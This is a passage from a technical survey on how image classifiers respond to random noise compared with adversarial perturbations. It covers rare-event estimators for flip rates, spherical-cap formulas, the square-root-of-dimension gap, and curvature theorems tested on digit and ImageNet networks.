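A comparison with an exact verifier, ERAN, suggests that 40 steps are sometimes too few. The test set was ACAS Xu, 45 networks that output steering advice for unmanned aircraft, with five safety properties for each. The sampling test and ERAN agreed on 210 of the 225 cases, accepting 107 and rejecting 103. ERAN was inconclusive on six. In the remaining nine, the sampling test accepted a property that ERAN did not certify.

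Tit and colleagues attribute these nine errors to the critical rate, 10⁻⁵⁰, being too high. If so, the violations occupy less than 10⁻⁵⁰ of the permitted region. The networks have only five inputs, so a cube of that volume would have sides 10⁻¹⁰ times as long as the region's, which is finer than the resolution of the single-precision arithmetic that networks usually run on. It seems at least as likely that the sampler missed larger regions of violations. Ten repeated runs gave the same decisions, but every run could have missed the same region.

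The test can still complement a certificate. An input that no allowed change can flip always passes, so the share of images that pass is an upper bound on the share that are robust. For four networks that classify digits, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, a fast certification method proved 22% of the images robust and the sampling test accepted 85%, so the true share is between those two figures.

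### Slow mixing and isolated regions

A Markov chain mixes well if a moderate number of steps moves a copy to a nearly independent position. In high dimension, few directions raise s and most large steps take it below the level, so the chain has to take small random steps, which mix slowly. All the methods so far treat the network as a black box, although back-propagation, the standard procedure for training networks, needs little computation to find the direction in which s rises fastest.

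Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, use this gradient to guide the steps. The sharp cut-off at each level does not suit gradient methods, so they replace it with a smooth weight, exp(−βV), where V is how far s lies below zero. At β = 0 all perturbations count equally. As the algorithm raises β, perturbations that do not flip the label lose their weight. The product of the average weights from each stage gives the flip rate.

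They checked the estimators on a linear score, where the exact answer is known. At a flip rate of 10⁻⁶, using the gradient helped only when the number of evaluations was small, but at 10⁻¹² it helped for every number of evaluations they tried. This is a fair test of mixing, but it is easy in another way because a flat boundary has a single connected region of flips.

On trained networks the differences were larger. For one digit image with a flip rate of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, Webb and colleagues' method gave estimates that were far too low until it used at least 500 steps per level, while the gradient version needed about ten. The reference flip rate came from a much longer run of the gradient method itself, so it is not independent evidence. For one photograph and the standard network ResNet18, the flip rate was about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, and Webb and colleagues' method returned zero even with long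 chains and large samples. This rate is large enough to check by brute force, since 10¹⁰ plain draws should contain about 110 flips.

Tit and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over infinitely many runs is correct. The estimate from a few runs can still be misleading. For example, if an estimator returns 10⁻⁶ in one run out of 1,000 and zero in the rest, its average is 10⁻⁹. That may be exactly right, but almost every tester who makes only a few runs would see only zeros.

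An isolated region of flips can produce this behaviour. Suppose flips occur only in a small pocket that contains one perturbation in a million and is surrounded by low values of s. Elsewhere, s rises gradually over a wide area but peaks just below zero. A first sample of 10,000 misses the pocket 99% of the time. The survivors then gather around the lower peak, the levels never reach zero, and the algorithm eventually stops and reports a flip rate of zero. A lower stopping threshold only makes it run longer. Gradients do not help either, since they lead towards the nearest peak. Plain sampling would do better here, because 10 million draws, as many as it takes to refill a single level, would contain about ten flips. The risk is even greater with N = 2, since after one replacement both perturbations descend from the same starting point.

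A tester can guard against this by drawing a plain sample alongside the splitting run and repeating the run from many fresh starts. The tester can also run an attack. If the attack finds a flip in the interior of a label-changing region that the noise can reach, the true flip rate is positive, and a reported zero means only that the splitting run missed that region or that the region's probability is below the threshold.

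### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different noise distribution, one that produces flips often. It corrects for the change by counting a flip at v as f(v)/g(v) instead of 1, where f is the density of the original noise and g that of the new noise. In the example with a flat boundary at 5.8, the tester can centre the Gaussian on the nearest boundary point. Half of the draws then flip the label, each with a tiny weight, and about 660 draws give a relative error of 10%, compared with 3 × 10¹⁰ draws for plain sampling.

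The method fails badly if the new distribution puts too little probability on part of the flip region. For example, adding a second flat boundary at 5.8 on the opposite side of x doubles the true flip rate, but draws centred on the first boundary reach the second with probability of about 2 × 10⁻³¹. In practice the estimate will be half the true value, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

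Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, avoid this by searching for every such centre. They assume Gaussian noise and a piecewise linear model, such as a ReLU network. Their algorithm first finds the most likely flip point, which is the nearest one if the noise has the same strength in all directions. It then removes everything beyond the plane that passes through that point perpendicular to the line from x. It repeats both steps on the remaining region until no flip point is left, then samples from a mixture of Gaussians centred on the points it found.

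Bai and colleagues define the rare event as the model's output exceeding a threshold. Their theorem guarantees that as the threshold rises and the event gets rarer, the number of draws their sampling procedure needs for a given relative error grows at most polynomially, while for plain sampling it grows exponentially. The theorem requires that the output can exceed any threshold with positive probability. A random forest averages a finite set of stored values, so its output has a maximum. The procedure still works for forests, but the theorem as stated does not cover them.

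Even where the theorem applies, it gives no error bound for a particular network at a particular noise level. Bousquet raises a similar objection to estimators that replace a slow simulation with a faster approximation, arguing that convergence in the limit is too weak for certifying critical systems. He asks for error bounds that hold at achievable sample sizes. A binomial interval for a plain count holds at any sample size, but it cannot establish very low flip rates.

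The search is the larger obstacle, because when the noise is equally strong in all directions, the first point it finds is at distance exactly Δ(x). The tester therefore has to solve the exact boundary distance problem before drawing any samples. Where this is feasible, the tester gets the flip rate in addition to the exact distance. It is infeasible on most image networks, and the guarantee no longer holds if a faster search misses some of the points.

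The same problem arises in estimating how often a language model produces a rare output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton compare five estimators on eight kinds of input, including English and Spanish text. On two small models, the two importance sampling methods had the lowest average error scores, between 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 6.5 and 6.9 for a constant guess. Neither method was best on every kind of input. In one model, their scores were 3.2 and 6.6 on the input type labelled "caps", and 3.7 and 2.2 on "hex".

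### What a tiny flip rate says about the boundary distance

Suppose a tester has overcome these problems and knows that the flip rate at radius r is 10⁻⁹. Any flip the sampler found gives an upper bound on Δ(x), and moving the flipped point towards x until the label changes tightens that bound.

A lower bound on Δ(x) requires an assumption about the shape of the boundary. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, Bai and colleagues show that log(1/p) approaches Δ(x)²/(2σ²) as the threshold for the event rises. In the example with p = 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ and σ = 1, this formula gives a boundary distance of 6.2, close to the true 5.8. But this is a limit for a fixed model and number of dimensions. At any given threshold, a narrow flip region can make p far smaller than the formula gives.

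Even a flat boundary can be close to x when the flip rate is tiny. For a CIFAR-10 photograph (d = 3,072), a flip rate of 10⁻⁹ at radius r means a flat boundary is only 0.11r from x. At a flip rate of 10⁻³⁵, the distance is 0.22r, so making flips 10²⁶ times rarer only doubles it.

This sensitivity also limits the value of a precise estimate. In the example with the boundary at 5.8, 10% stronger noise raises the flip rate about twentyfold. As Wang and colleagues point out, testers rarely know the real noise distribution, so a 10% error in estimating p will often be small compared with the error from choosing the wrong noise.

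If the boundary is not flat, it can be much closer to x. Suppose the label of a digit image with d = 784 flips for every perturbation longer than 0.01 whose direction lies within 45 degrees of one fixed direction. Such a cone would cover about 15% of all directions in three dimensions, but it covers only about 3 × 10⁻¹²⁰ of them in 784. The flip rate at every radius above 0.01 is therefore below 10⁻¹⁰⁹, the threshold at which Webb and colleagues report zero, so even a perfect sampler would return zero although the boundary is only 0.01 away. They acknowledge this limitation and note that the distance to the closest flip may matter more than the flip rate when someone chooses perturbations deliberately.

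## Flat decision boundaries: the exact flip rate and the square-root-of-dimension gap

A linear classifier cannot produce a narrow cone of flips like the one in the last example, because its decision boundary is flat. The flip rate therefore depends only on the dimension d and the ratio of r to the boundary distance.

Suppose a classifier predicts one of two labels when f(x) = w·x + b is positive and the other when it is negative, where w is a vector of d weights and b is a constant. The distance from x to the boundary is Δ(x) = |f(x)|/‖w‖, and the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is parallel to w. A random perturbation is v = r·u, where u has length 1 and z is the component of u towards the boundary. The perturbation moves the input a distance rz towards the boundary, so the label flips when z is at least Δ(x)/r. The directions u that satisfy this condition form a spherical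 cap, and the flip rate is the cap's share of the sphere's area.

### The relative area of a spherical cap

One way to find this share is to cut the sphere into thin slices. All directions at an angle θ from the shortest path to the boundary form a smaller sphere of radius sin θ, with one dimension fewer, and the area of the slice is proportional to sin^(d−2) θ. The cap ends at the angle φ for which cos φ = Δ/r. The flip rate is therefore

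p(x, r) = ∫₀^φ sin^(d−2) θ dθ / ∫₀^π sin^(d−2) θ dθ.

*A Quantum Speed-Up for Approximating the Top Eigenvectors of a Matrix* (2024) derives the area of a cap with the same integral. In two dimensions the integrand is 1, so the flip rate is φ/180°, which is one third at r = 2Δ, as in the earlier picture. In three dimensions the flip rate is (1 − Δ/r)/2, which is one quarter at r = 2Δ.

There is also a closed form. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (2020) notes that 1 − z² follows the Beta distribution with parameters (d − 1)/2 and 1/2. A flip requires z² to be at least (Δ/r)² and z to be positive, and z is positive half the time whatever its size. Hence

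p(x, r) = ½ · I_s((d − 1)/2, 1/2), with s = 1 − (Δ/r)²,

where I_s is the regularised incomplete beta function, the probability that a variable with this Beta distribution is at most s. *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021) gives the same formula for the area and credits it to Li (2011). Standard software evaluates it instantly, so nobody needs to sample a linear classifier to learn its flip rate.

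The formula applies when r ≥ Δ, and the flip rate is zero for smaller r. As r grows, the flip rate rises towards one half but never reaches it, because more than half of the sphere is always on x's side of the plane. The noise radius is therefore infinite for any tolerated rate q of one half or more.

### Where the square root comes from

The squares of the d components of u add up to 1, and no component is special, so each square averages 1/d. A typical component therefore has size 1/√d. In high dimension, z is close to a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which gives

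p(x, r) ≈ 1 − Φ(√d · Δ/r),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. Let z_q be the value that such a variable exceeds with probability q, which is 2.33 for q = 1%. Setting the flip rate equal to q and solving for the radius gives

R_q(x) ≈ √d · Δ(x)/z_q.

The table compares this approximation with the exact noise radius, and also lists the exact flip rate at twice the boundary distance.

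| d | Flip rate at r = 2Δ | Exact R_q, q = 1% | √d · Δ/z_q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.0005Δ | 0.61Δ |
| 10 | 5.9% | 1.46Δ | 1.36Δ |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.33Δ | 4.30Δ |
| 784 (handwritten digit) | 3 × 10⁻⁵¹ | 12.0Δ | 12.0Δ |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10 photograph) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴ | 23.8Δ | 23.8Δ |

The approximation is useless in two dimensions because it gives a noise radius smaller than the distance to the boundary. By d = 100, it is within 1% of the exact value.

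The factor of √d arises partly from measuring noise by its total length. Noise of length r changes each pixel by about r/√d. At the noise radius, this typical change per pixel is Δ/z_q, or 0.43Δ for q = 1%, in any high dimension. Adding a border of blank pixels that the classifier ignores leaves both this per-pixel change and the boundary distance the same, but it increases the noise radius because part of the noise now falls on the border, where it has no effect. A larger image format can therefore increase the noise radius without making the classifier more reliable.

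With more than two labels, a linear classifier has a flat boundary between the label of x and each of the others. The nearest boundary alone makes the flip rate at least as large as the formula's. The flip rate is also at most the formula's rate times the number of other labels, since no boundary is closer than Δ. For ten labels, q = 1% and d = 2,500, these bounds put the noise radius between 16.4Δ and 21.5Δ, so the number of labels matters much less than the dimension.

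### How quickly flips vanish

At a fixed ratio of r to Δ, each extra dimension multiplies the flip rate by roughly √(1 − (Δ/r)²), which is 0.87 at r = 2Δ. At that ratio, the flip rate in 3,072 dimensions is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴. A tester would need about 5 × 10¹⁹³ draws to expect one flip, even though a perturbation half as long as the noise can change the label.

The radius at which flips appear shrinks slowly as the number of draws grows. For d = 3,072, 500 draws give an expected one flip at radius 19.3Δ, and a million draws give one at 11.7Δ. However, a tester can find Δ without sampling near the boundary, by measuring the flip rate at a large radius, where flips are common, and applying the formula. For instance, a 1% flip rate at radius r gives Δ = r/23.8 for the same d. This method is valid only if the boundary is flat.

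The normal approximation is also inaccurate in the far tail. At r = 2Δ and d = 3,072, it gives a flip rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹, which is too high by a factor of 10²⁵. The approximation replaces (1 − (Δ/r)²)^(d/2) with exp(−d(Δ/r)²/2), which is accurate only if d(Δ/r)⁴ is small. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, this quantity is about 0.01 at a flip rate of 1%, but 192 at r = 2Δ. The exact formula is therefore better for computing very small flip rates.

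### Theorem 5.3 and its slack

Fawzi and colleagues proved the square-root relation as a pair of inequalities, without the exact formula. Their Theorem 5.3 covers linear classifiers and any q below 1/12. Writing Δ and R_q for averages over the data, it states that

max(C₁√d, 1) · Δ ≤ R_q ≤ C̃₂ · Δ ≤ C₂√d · Δ,

with the constants

- C₁ = 1/√(2 ln(2/q)),
- C̃₂ = 1/√(1 − (12q)^(1/d)),
- C₂ = 1/√(1 − 12q).

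The proof works at each input separately and then averages. It starts from bounds on the area of a cap in a 2002 textbook by Matoušek. For t = Δ/r of at least √(2/d), the cap's share of the sphere lies between 1/(6t√d) and 1/(2t√d) times (1 − t²)^((d−1)/2). Fawzi and colleagues simplify this to

(1/12)(1 − t²)^d ≤ p(x, r) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/2),

which holds for every t from 0 up to 1. Setting the right-hand side equal to q gives a radius of C₁√d · Δ. The flip rate there is at most q, so the noise radius is at least that large. Setting the left-hand side equal to q gives the radius C̃₂ · Δ, where the flip rate has already reached q. For the last inequality, they show that C̃₂/√d falls as d grows, and replace it with its value at d = 1, which is C₂.

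Because the exact value is known, the table can give the slack of every step for q = 1% and d = 2,500. Two of its rows come from solving Matoušek's bounds numerically, without the simplification.

| Bound on R_q | Value | Divided by the exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 5.3, lower bound | 15.4Δ | 0.71 |
| Matoušek's bounds, lower | 20.4Δ | 0.95 |
| Exact | 21.5Δ | 1 |
| Matoušek's bounds, upper | 24.4Δ | 1.14 |
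| Theorem 5.3, upper bound with C̃₂ | 34.3Δ | 1.60 |
| Theorem 5.3, upper bound with C₂ | 53.3Δ | 2.48 |

Most of the slack thus comes from the algebra used to simplify the constants. In the lower bound on the flip rate, the simplification doubles the exponent from about d/2 to d, which loosens the bound on the radius by a factor of √2 when q is small. Using the value at d = 1 for a classifier with 2,500 inputs loosens the simplest bound by another factor of 1.55.

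The slack also changes with q. At q = 10⁻⁹ and the same d, the lower bound is 9% below the exact value and the upper bound with C̃₂ is 40% above it, but the upper bound with C₂ is six times too large. As q approaches 1/12, both upper bounds grow without limit in high dimension, while the exact noise radius is about 0.72√d · Δ. Fawzi and colleagues say the theorem is tight at q = 0, where the noise radius equals the boundary distance. This is true with C̃₂, but the bound with C₂ is still too large by a factor of √d.

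Sutton and colleagues later proved a bound for noise drawn from the solid ball. The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius √(r² − Δ²), so the flip rate is at most ½(1 − (Δ/r)²)^(d/2). For q = 1% and d = 2,500, the noise radius must therefore be at least 17.9Δ. The exact value for the ball is also 21.5Δ, so their lower bound is tighter than the one in Theorem 5.3 and just as short.

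This slack doesn't affect the main conclusion, because both of the theorem's bounds grow like √d. It matters only if someone uses the theorem to convert a measured noise radius into a boundary distance. At d = 2,500, a noise radius of 1 corresponds to a boundary distance of 0.047, but the theorem only guarantees that the distance is between 0.029 and 0.065.

### Images with one line

To illustrate the theorem, Fawzi and colleagues constructed square images of √d by √d pixels, each with a single line of bright pixels. In one class the line is vertical and every pixel has a small amount a added to it. In the other class the line is horizontal and every pixel has a subtracted. Their linear classifier is

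f_lin(x) = (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d − 1,

which ignores the direction of the line and looks only at the total brightness. The line contributes √d to the sum in either class, so f_lin(x) is √d·a for vertical lines and −√d·a for horizontal ones. It never makes a mistake. Its weight vector has length 1, so the boundary distance of every image is √d·a. With a = 0.1/√d, this is 0.1 for any image size.

For 50 × 50 images, d is 2,500 and a is 0.002. Darkening every pixel of a vertical-line image by 0.002, a change that nobody would notice, brings it to the boundary. Random noise must have a length of 2.15 to flip 1% of the labels, which is about 0.043 per pixel, or more than 21 times as much. It must be larger because random changes mostly cancel in the sum, while the changes from uniform darkening all add up. To reach the boundary, the total brightness has to fall by 2,500 × 0.002 = 5. With independent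 changes of 0.043 per pixel, the total's standard deviation is only about √2,500 × 0.043 = 2.15, so a fall of 5 is a 2.33-standard-deviation event.

Fawzi and colleagues report the theorem's lower bound, which is that the noise radius at this size is at least 15 times the boundary distance. The exact ratio is 21.5, and the difference from 15 is due to slack in the proof. The gap between 21.5 and 1 would remain even if the proof gave a tight bound.

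No error-free linear classifier has a larger average boundary distance on these images than f_lin. The two class means are 2√d·a apart, and the average boundary distance of an error-free linear classifier is at most half of that, which f_lin attains. A quadratic classifier can instead detect the direction of the line, and in the 2 × 2 case its boundary distance is 0.71 however small a is.

### Noise that favours some directions

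The factor √d assumes noise without a preferred direction. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extend the result to Gaussian noise whose coordinates can have different variances and be correlated. They scale the noise so that the variances sum to 1, then ask what factor it must be multiplied by to reach a flip rate of q.

If the noise component towards the boundary has standard deviation s, the required multiple is exactly Δ/(z_q·s), because a weighted sum of Gaussian coordinates is Gaussian. For equal and independent coordinates, s is 1/√d, which gives √d · Δ/z_q again, now without approximation. Franceschi and colleagues prove bounds with the same dependence on s for any q below 1/3. At q = 1%, their lower and upper bounds are 0.33Δ/s and 1.10Δ/s, and the exact value is 0.43Δ/s.

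Applied to f_lin on 50 × 50 images, the formula shows which features of the noise matter:

- Noise on only 100 of the 2,500 pixels still needs a multiple of 21.5Δ. Each of these pixels gets more noise, and this exactly makes up for their smaller number.
- If the pixels in each 5 × 5 block change together, the multiple drops to 4.3Δ, because there are fewer independent changes to cancel.
- If the whole image brightens or darkens at once, the multiple is 0.43Δ. This is less than the boundary distance because a Gaussian draw can be several times longer than its typical length.

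The noise that Wang and colleagues trained to cause errors also changes nearby pixels together, which may partly explain why it flips so many more labels than independent noise.

The ratio of the noise radius to the boundary distance also depends on how we measure length. With the Euclidean norm, it is the same for every linear classifier in a given dimension. It varies between classifiers if we measure a perturbation by its largest change to any pixel and draw every pixel's change uniformly up to that limit. At q = 1%, the ratio is then about 37 for f_lin but 1.02 for a classifier that uses only one pixel, because noise on the other 2,499 pixels has no effect and the problem is one-dimensional. Franceschi and colleagues show that for weights in a random direction, the ratio is typically of order √d under this measure too.

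### Handwritten digits and photographs

Measurements on real images match the flat formula closely. In the 2015 experiments discussed earlier, Fawzi and colleagues trained support vector machines, which try to place the boundary as far as possible from the training points. The digit task was to tell handwritten fours from fives, with 2,000 training and 1,000 test images, each shifted by up to three pixels. The photograph task was to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images each for training and testing. Both tasks used the image scaling, attack and line search described earlier, with q = 1%. The distances in the table are averages over the training images.

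| Task | Classifier | Test error | Attack distance | Sampled noise radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12.1 |
| Digits | Degree 2 | 1% | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11.3 |
| Digits | Degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10.5 |
| Photographs | Linear | 21.3% | 0.04 | 0.94 | 23.5 |
| Photographs | Degree 2 | 15.3% | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24.3 |
| Photographs | Degree 3 | 15% | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22.3 |

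Comparing the linear result on digits with the formula requires the input dimension d. Standard digit images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, which agrees with an appendix to the journal version, where Fawzi and colleagues equate 3.96/√d with about 0.1414, implying √d = 28. The formula then gives a ratio of 28/2.33 = 12.0, and the measured ratio is 12.1. If the shifts had enlarged the images to 34 × 34 pixels, the predicted ratio would be 14.6, which is outside the range of 11.4 to 13.0 allowed by rounding in the published figures. For the photographs, the predicted ratio is 23.8 and the measured ratio is 23.5, though the distance is rounded to 0.04, so the measured ratio could be anywhere from about 21 to 27.

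These comparisons can use averages because the ratio is the same at every input of a linear classifier. They also quantify the earlier conclusion that geometry causes the gap between 0.97 and 0.08. Sampling error and a suboptimal attack can together explain a discrepancy of at most a few per cent, unless their effects cancel.

Franceschi and colleagues ran a similar test on a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% test accuracy. They used q = 1.5%, 1,000 test images and several ways of measuring the length of the noise, and fitted a single constant, 0.72, for all of them. For Euclidean noise, their formula gives a noise radius of 14.3Δ, while the exact value is 12.9Δ. The formula is therefore about 10% too high in the one case where the answer does not depend on the weights, which is a reasonable error given that the same constant also covers the other cases.

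The limit on robustness for linear classifiers is much less informative on these data than on the one-line images. With equally frequent classes and images of length 1, the general version of the theorem says the average boundary distance is at most half the distance between the class means plus four times the error rate. For the digits this limit is 0.14 + 4 × 0.048 = 0.33, using the training error, and the measured distance is 0.08. For the photographs it is 0.06 + 4 × 0.145 = 0.64, sixteen times the measured 0.04. Fawzi and colleagues attribute the fragility of the digit classifier to the small distance between the class means. That explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because the error term is larger than the term for the means in both tasks.

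The polynomial classifiers have curved boundaries, so the flat formula need not apply to them. The table clearly shows that the gap between noise and attack persists for these classifiers, as Fawzi and colleagues conclude. On the digits, however, the ratio falls to 11.3 for degree 2 and 10.5 for degree 3, both too far below 12.0 to be explained by rounding. One possible cause is that the attack overestimates the boundary distance. Overestimates of 6% for degree 2 and 15% for degree 3 would mean that both true ratios are 12.0, and errors of about this size are common in attacks on other classifiers. A boundary that bends around x would also lower the ratio, because it puts more of the sphere on the far side than a flat boundary at the same distance.

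## Curved boundaries and trained networks: how well the flat formula predicts

Slight curvature in the boundary is enough to make the flat formula inaccurate, because random noise moves an input much further along the boundary than towards it. For a CIFAR-10 photograph (d = 3,072), noise that flips the label 1% of the time has a length of 23.8Δ. A flip requires moving only Δ towards the boundary, so nearly all of the noise is movement along it.

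Suppose the boundary is part of a large sphere of radius R. At a sideways distance r from the boundary point nearest x, it departs from a flat boundary by about r²/(2R). If x is inside that sphere, the boundary bends around x, and a perturbation needs to move only about Δ − r²/(2R) toward the boundary to flip the label. The flipped part of the noise sphere is then larger than the flat cap. If x is outside, the boundary bends away, so a flip needs about Δ + r²/(2R) and the flipped part is smaller than the flat cap.

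The table gives the radius at which the flip rate first reaches 1% for d = 3,072. (For boundaries that bend away from x, R_q itself is infinite, as in the small-disc example.)

| Radius of curvature R | Bends around x | Bends away from x |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 23.8Δ | 23.8Δ |
| 10,000Δ | 23.2Δ | 24.5Δ |
| 2,000Δ | 21.2Δ | 28.7Δ |
| 1,000Δ | 19.4Δ | never |
| 100Δ | 10.6Δ | never |

If the boundary is 1 cm from x, a radius of curvature of 1,000Δ is 10 metres, and the boundary would look straight on paper. Yet if it bends away from x, the flip rate peaks at about 0.66% and then falls as the noise gets longer. With a radius of curvature of 100Δ, the peak is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, so no practical number of draws would find a flip at any noise length.

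Real boundaries can bend by different amounts in different directions, curving around x in some and away from it in others. Random noise spreads its length almost evenly over all directions, so its flip rate depends mainly on the average curvature. If the boundary has a radius of curvature of 100Δ in 30 of the 3,072 directions and is flat in the rest, the noise radius changes by about 3%. A theorem that holds for every boundary with a given maximum curvature must allow for a larger effect.

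### The curvature theorem

Fawzi and colleagues proved such a theorem in 2016 for a range of perturbations between random noise and an attack, which they call semi-random noise. They choose m random directions, and an attacker looks for the shortest label-changing perturbation, of length Δ_S, in the m-dimensional subspace S that these directions span. With m = d the attacker can use every direction, so Δ_S is the boundary distance Δ. With m = 1 the attacker can only move back and forth along one random line.

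For a flat boundary, what matters is how much of the shortest perturbation's direction lies in the subspace. A random m-dimensional subspace captures a share of about m/d of the squared length of any fixed direction, so

Δ_S ≈ √(d/m) · Δ.

By this law, an attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times longer than the shortest one. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 dimensions, the typical factor falls from about 390 with one random direction to about 120 with ten.

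To extend the law to curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature κ by fitting balls. At each boundary point, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it, and they do the same on the other side. The smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary is 1/κ. A flat boundary has κ = 0, and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R. For two labels, the theorem requires

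κΔ ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) · (m/d),

and states that, with probability at least 1 − 4δ over the choice of subspace,

(1 − 0.625c) · √(ζ₁d/m) ≤ Δ_S/Δ ≤ (1 + 2.25c) · √(ζ₂d/m), where c = κΔζ₂d/m.

The constants ζ₁ and ζ₂ allow for the luck of the draw in choosing the subspace:

- ζ₁ = 1/(1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m)
- ζ₂ = 1/max(δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m))))

Both approach 1 as m grows. The longest perturbation relevant to the theorem has length about √(ζ₂d/m) · Δ, and at that distance the condition on κ keeps the boundary within about Δ/10 of its tangent plane.

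With L labels, the condition applies to the boundary between the predicted label and each nearby competing label. Each boundary must be considered separately because two can meet at a sharp corner, where the combined boundary has infinite curvature. The constants become 0.875 and 1.45, and the probability becomes 1 − 4(L + 2)δ. For ImageNet's 1,000 labels, m = 1,505 and a probability of 96%, the theorem gives a Δ_S between 8.0Δ and 16.0Δ if each boundary's radius of curvature is always at least about 600 times the distance to that boundary.

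The theorem is much weaker for purely random noise. With m = 1 and δ = 5%, it places the distance to the boundary along a random line between 0.31√d · Δ and 33√d · Δ. For an exactly flat boundary, 90% of random lines reach it between 0.51√d · Δ and 16√d · Δ, so the theorem's bounds are loose by a factor of about 1.7 at the lower end and 2.1 at the upper end. The rest of the range is actual variation in distance, since some random lines run almost parallel to the boundary. These lines also make the curvature condition extremely strict. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, it requires a radius of curvature of at least 17 million Δ, although a radius of 10,000Δ is enough to keep the 1% noise radius within about 3% of the flat value.

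The networks in the experiments may not meet the condition. ReLU networks have boundaries made of flat pieces joined at kinks, and no ball on the narrow side of a kink can touch the kink, so κ is infinite. The experiments therefore test whether the square-root law holds beyond the cases covered by its proof.

### Attacks in random subspaces

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on four image networks, using 1,000 images per network. For each image, they drew a random subspace and ran an attack restricted to it. The attack was similar to DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat and steps towards it. They then ran the same kind of attack without the restriction, divided the restricted perturbation's length by the unrestricted one's, and multiplied the result by √(m/d). If the law were exact, this normalised ratio would be 1.

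For subspaces with a quarter of the dimensions, the average was 1.00 or 1.01 for every network. The table compares the smallest subspaces in the experiment, m ≈ d/100, with a calculation for a single flat boundary. The figures after ± are standard deviations across images.

| Network | d | m | Flat boundary | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 784 | 8 | 1.11 ± 0.32 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
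| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 31 | 1.02 ± 0.13 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,505 | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,505 | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The flat prediction is above 1 for small m because an unlucky subspace lengthens the perturbation more than a lucky one shortens it. With 1,000 images, the averages have a sampling error of 0.002 to 0.011, so the small differences from the prediction are real. On the digits, the ratio is lower than predicted, perhaps because an attacker in a subspace can choose among nine competing labels. On the photographs, it is a few per cent higher, either because the boundaries bend slightly away from the images or because the attack loses more accuracy in a subspace than in the full space.

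The subspaces in these measurements all give the attacker many directions to combine, so the results support the law for semi-random noise. They are weaker evidence for random noise, which requires the boundary to stay nearly flat over a much longer distance. Fawzi and colleagues also examined curvature directly by plotting two-dimensional slices of the boundary, each containing the shortest perturbation and a random direction. The fragments of boundary in these slices were nearly straight except where boundaries between different labels meet. Using the slices to estimate κ, they found that the theorem's condition held for m = d/1,000, but that is still about 150 directions on ImageNet, so this check also covers only semi-random noise. In addition, a random slice shows something close to the average curvature, whereas κ depends on the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary.

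Fawzi and colleagues also tested structured perturbations, made only by combining copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in random positions and sizes, with about one copy for every 228 input dimensions. By the law, the shortest such perturbation that changes the label should be about 15 times longer than the shortest without this restriction. They found one that changed the label to "pineapple" and was not visible in the image. The theorem does not cover this case because the subspace spanned by the copies is not uniformly random.

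### Locally flat boundaries and other kinds of noise

Franceschi and colleagues replaced the curvature condition with one that can hold for networks whose boundaries have kinks. They draw two planes parallel to the boundary's tangent at the point nearest to x, at distances (1 − γ)Δ and (1 + γ)Δ from x. The classifier is locally approximately flat if, within a distance η of x, every input before the first plane has x's label and every input beyond the second has a different one. The boundary can have any shape between the planes.

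Under this condition, the bounds on the noise radius for linear classifiers also apply, with the lower bound multiplied by 1 − γ and the upper bound by 1 + γ. The distance η must be at least the upper bound on the noise radius, so the "local" region extends tens of boundary distances for a small photograph and hundreds for a large one. Gaussian draws can land outside this region, so the proof for Gaussian noise uses q/2 in the lower bound and 3q/2 in the upper bound.

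The theorem covers other ways of measuring noise too. The ℓ_p norm of a perturbation is (Σ|vᵢ|^p)^(1/p). With p = 2 this is the Euclidean norm, and as p grows it approaches the largest change to any one entry. If noise is uniform over all perturbations up to a given ℓ_p norm, the ratio of the noise radius to the boundary distance in that norm is of order

d^(1/p) · ‖g‖_p′ / ‖g‖₂, with 1/p + 1/p′ = 1,

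where g is the gradient of the score difference at the nearest boundary point. This gradient plays the role of the weight vector in a linear classifier.

Franceschi and colleagues tested the result on VGG-19 with 200 ImageNet photographs and q = 1.5%, again using DeepFool for the boundary distance. They kept the constant 0.72 fitted to the linear digit classifier and treated the direction of g as random. They report accurate predictions for every p they tried. This is good evidence that the scaling with dimension holds on a large network, but the test is too coarse to detect small departures from flatness. For p = 2, their estimate is about 10% above the exact value for a flat boundary, as it was for the digits. For the largest-change norm, their estimate is 0.41√d times the boundary distance, while the exact factor is 0.64√d if the entries of g are normally distributed. A gradient concentrated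 on fewer pixels would lower the exact value, which may be why one constant fits both cases.

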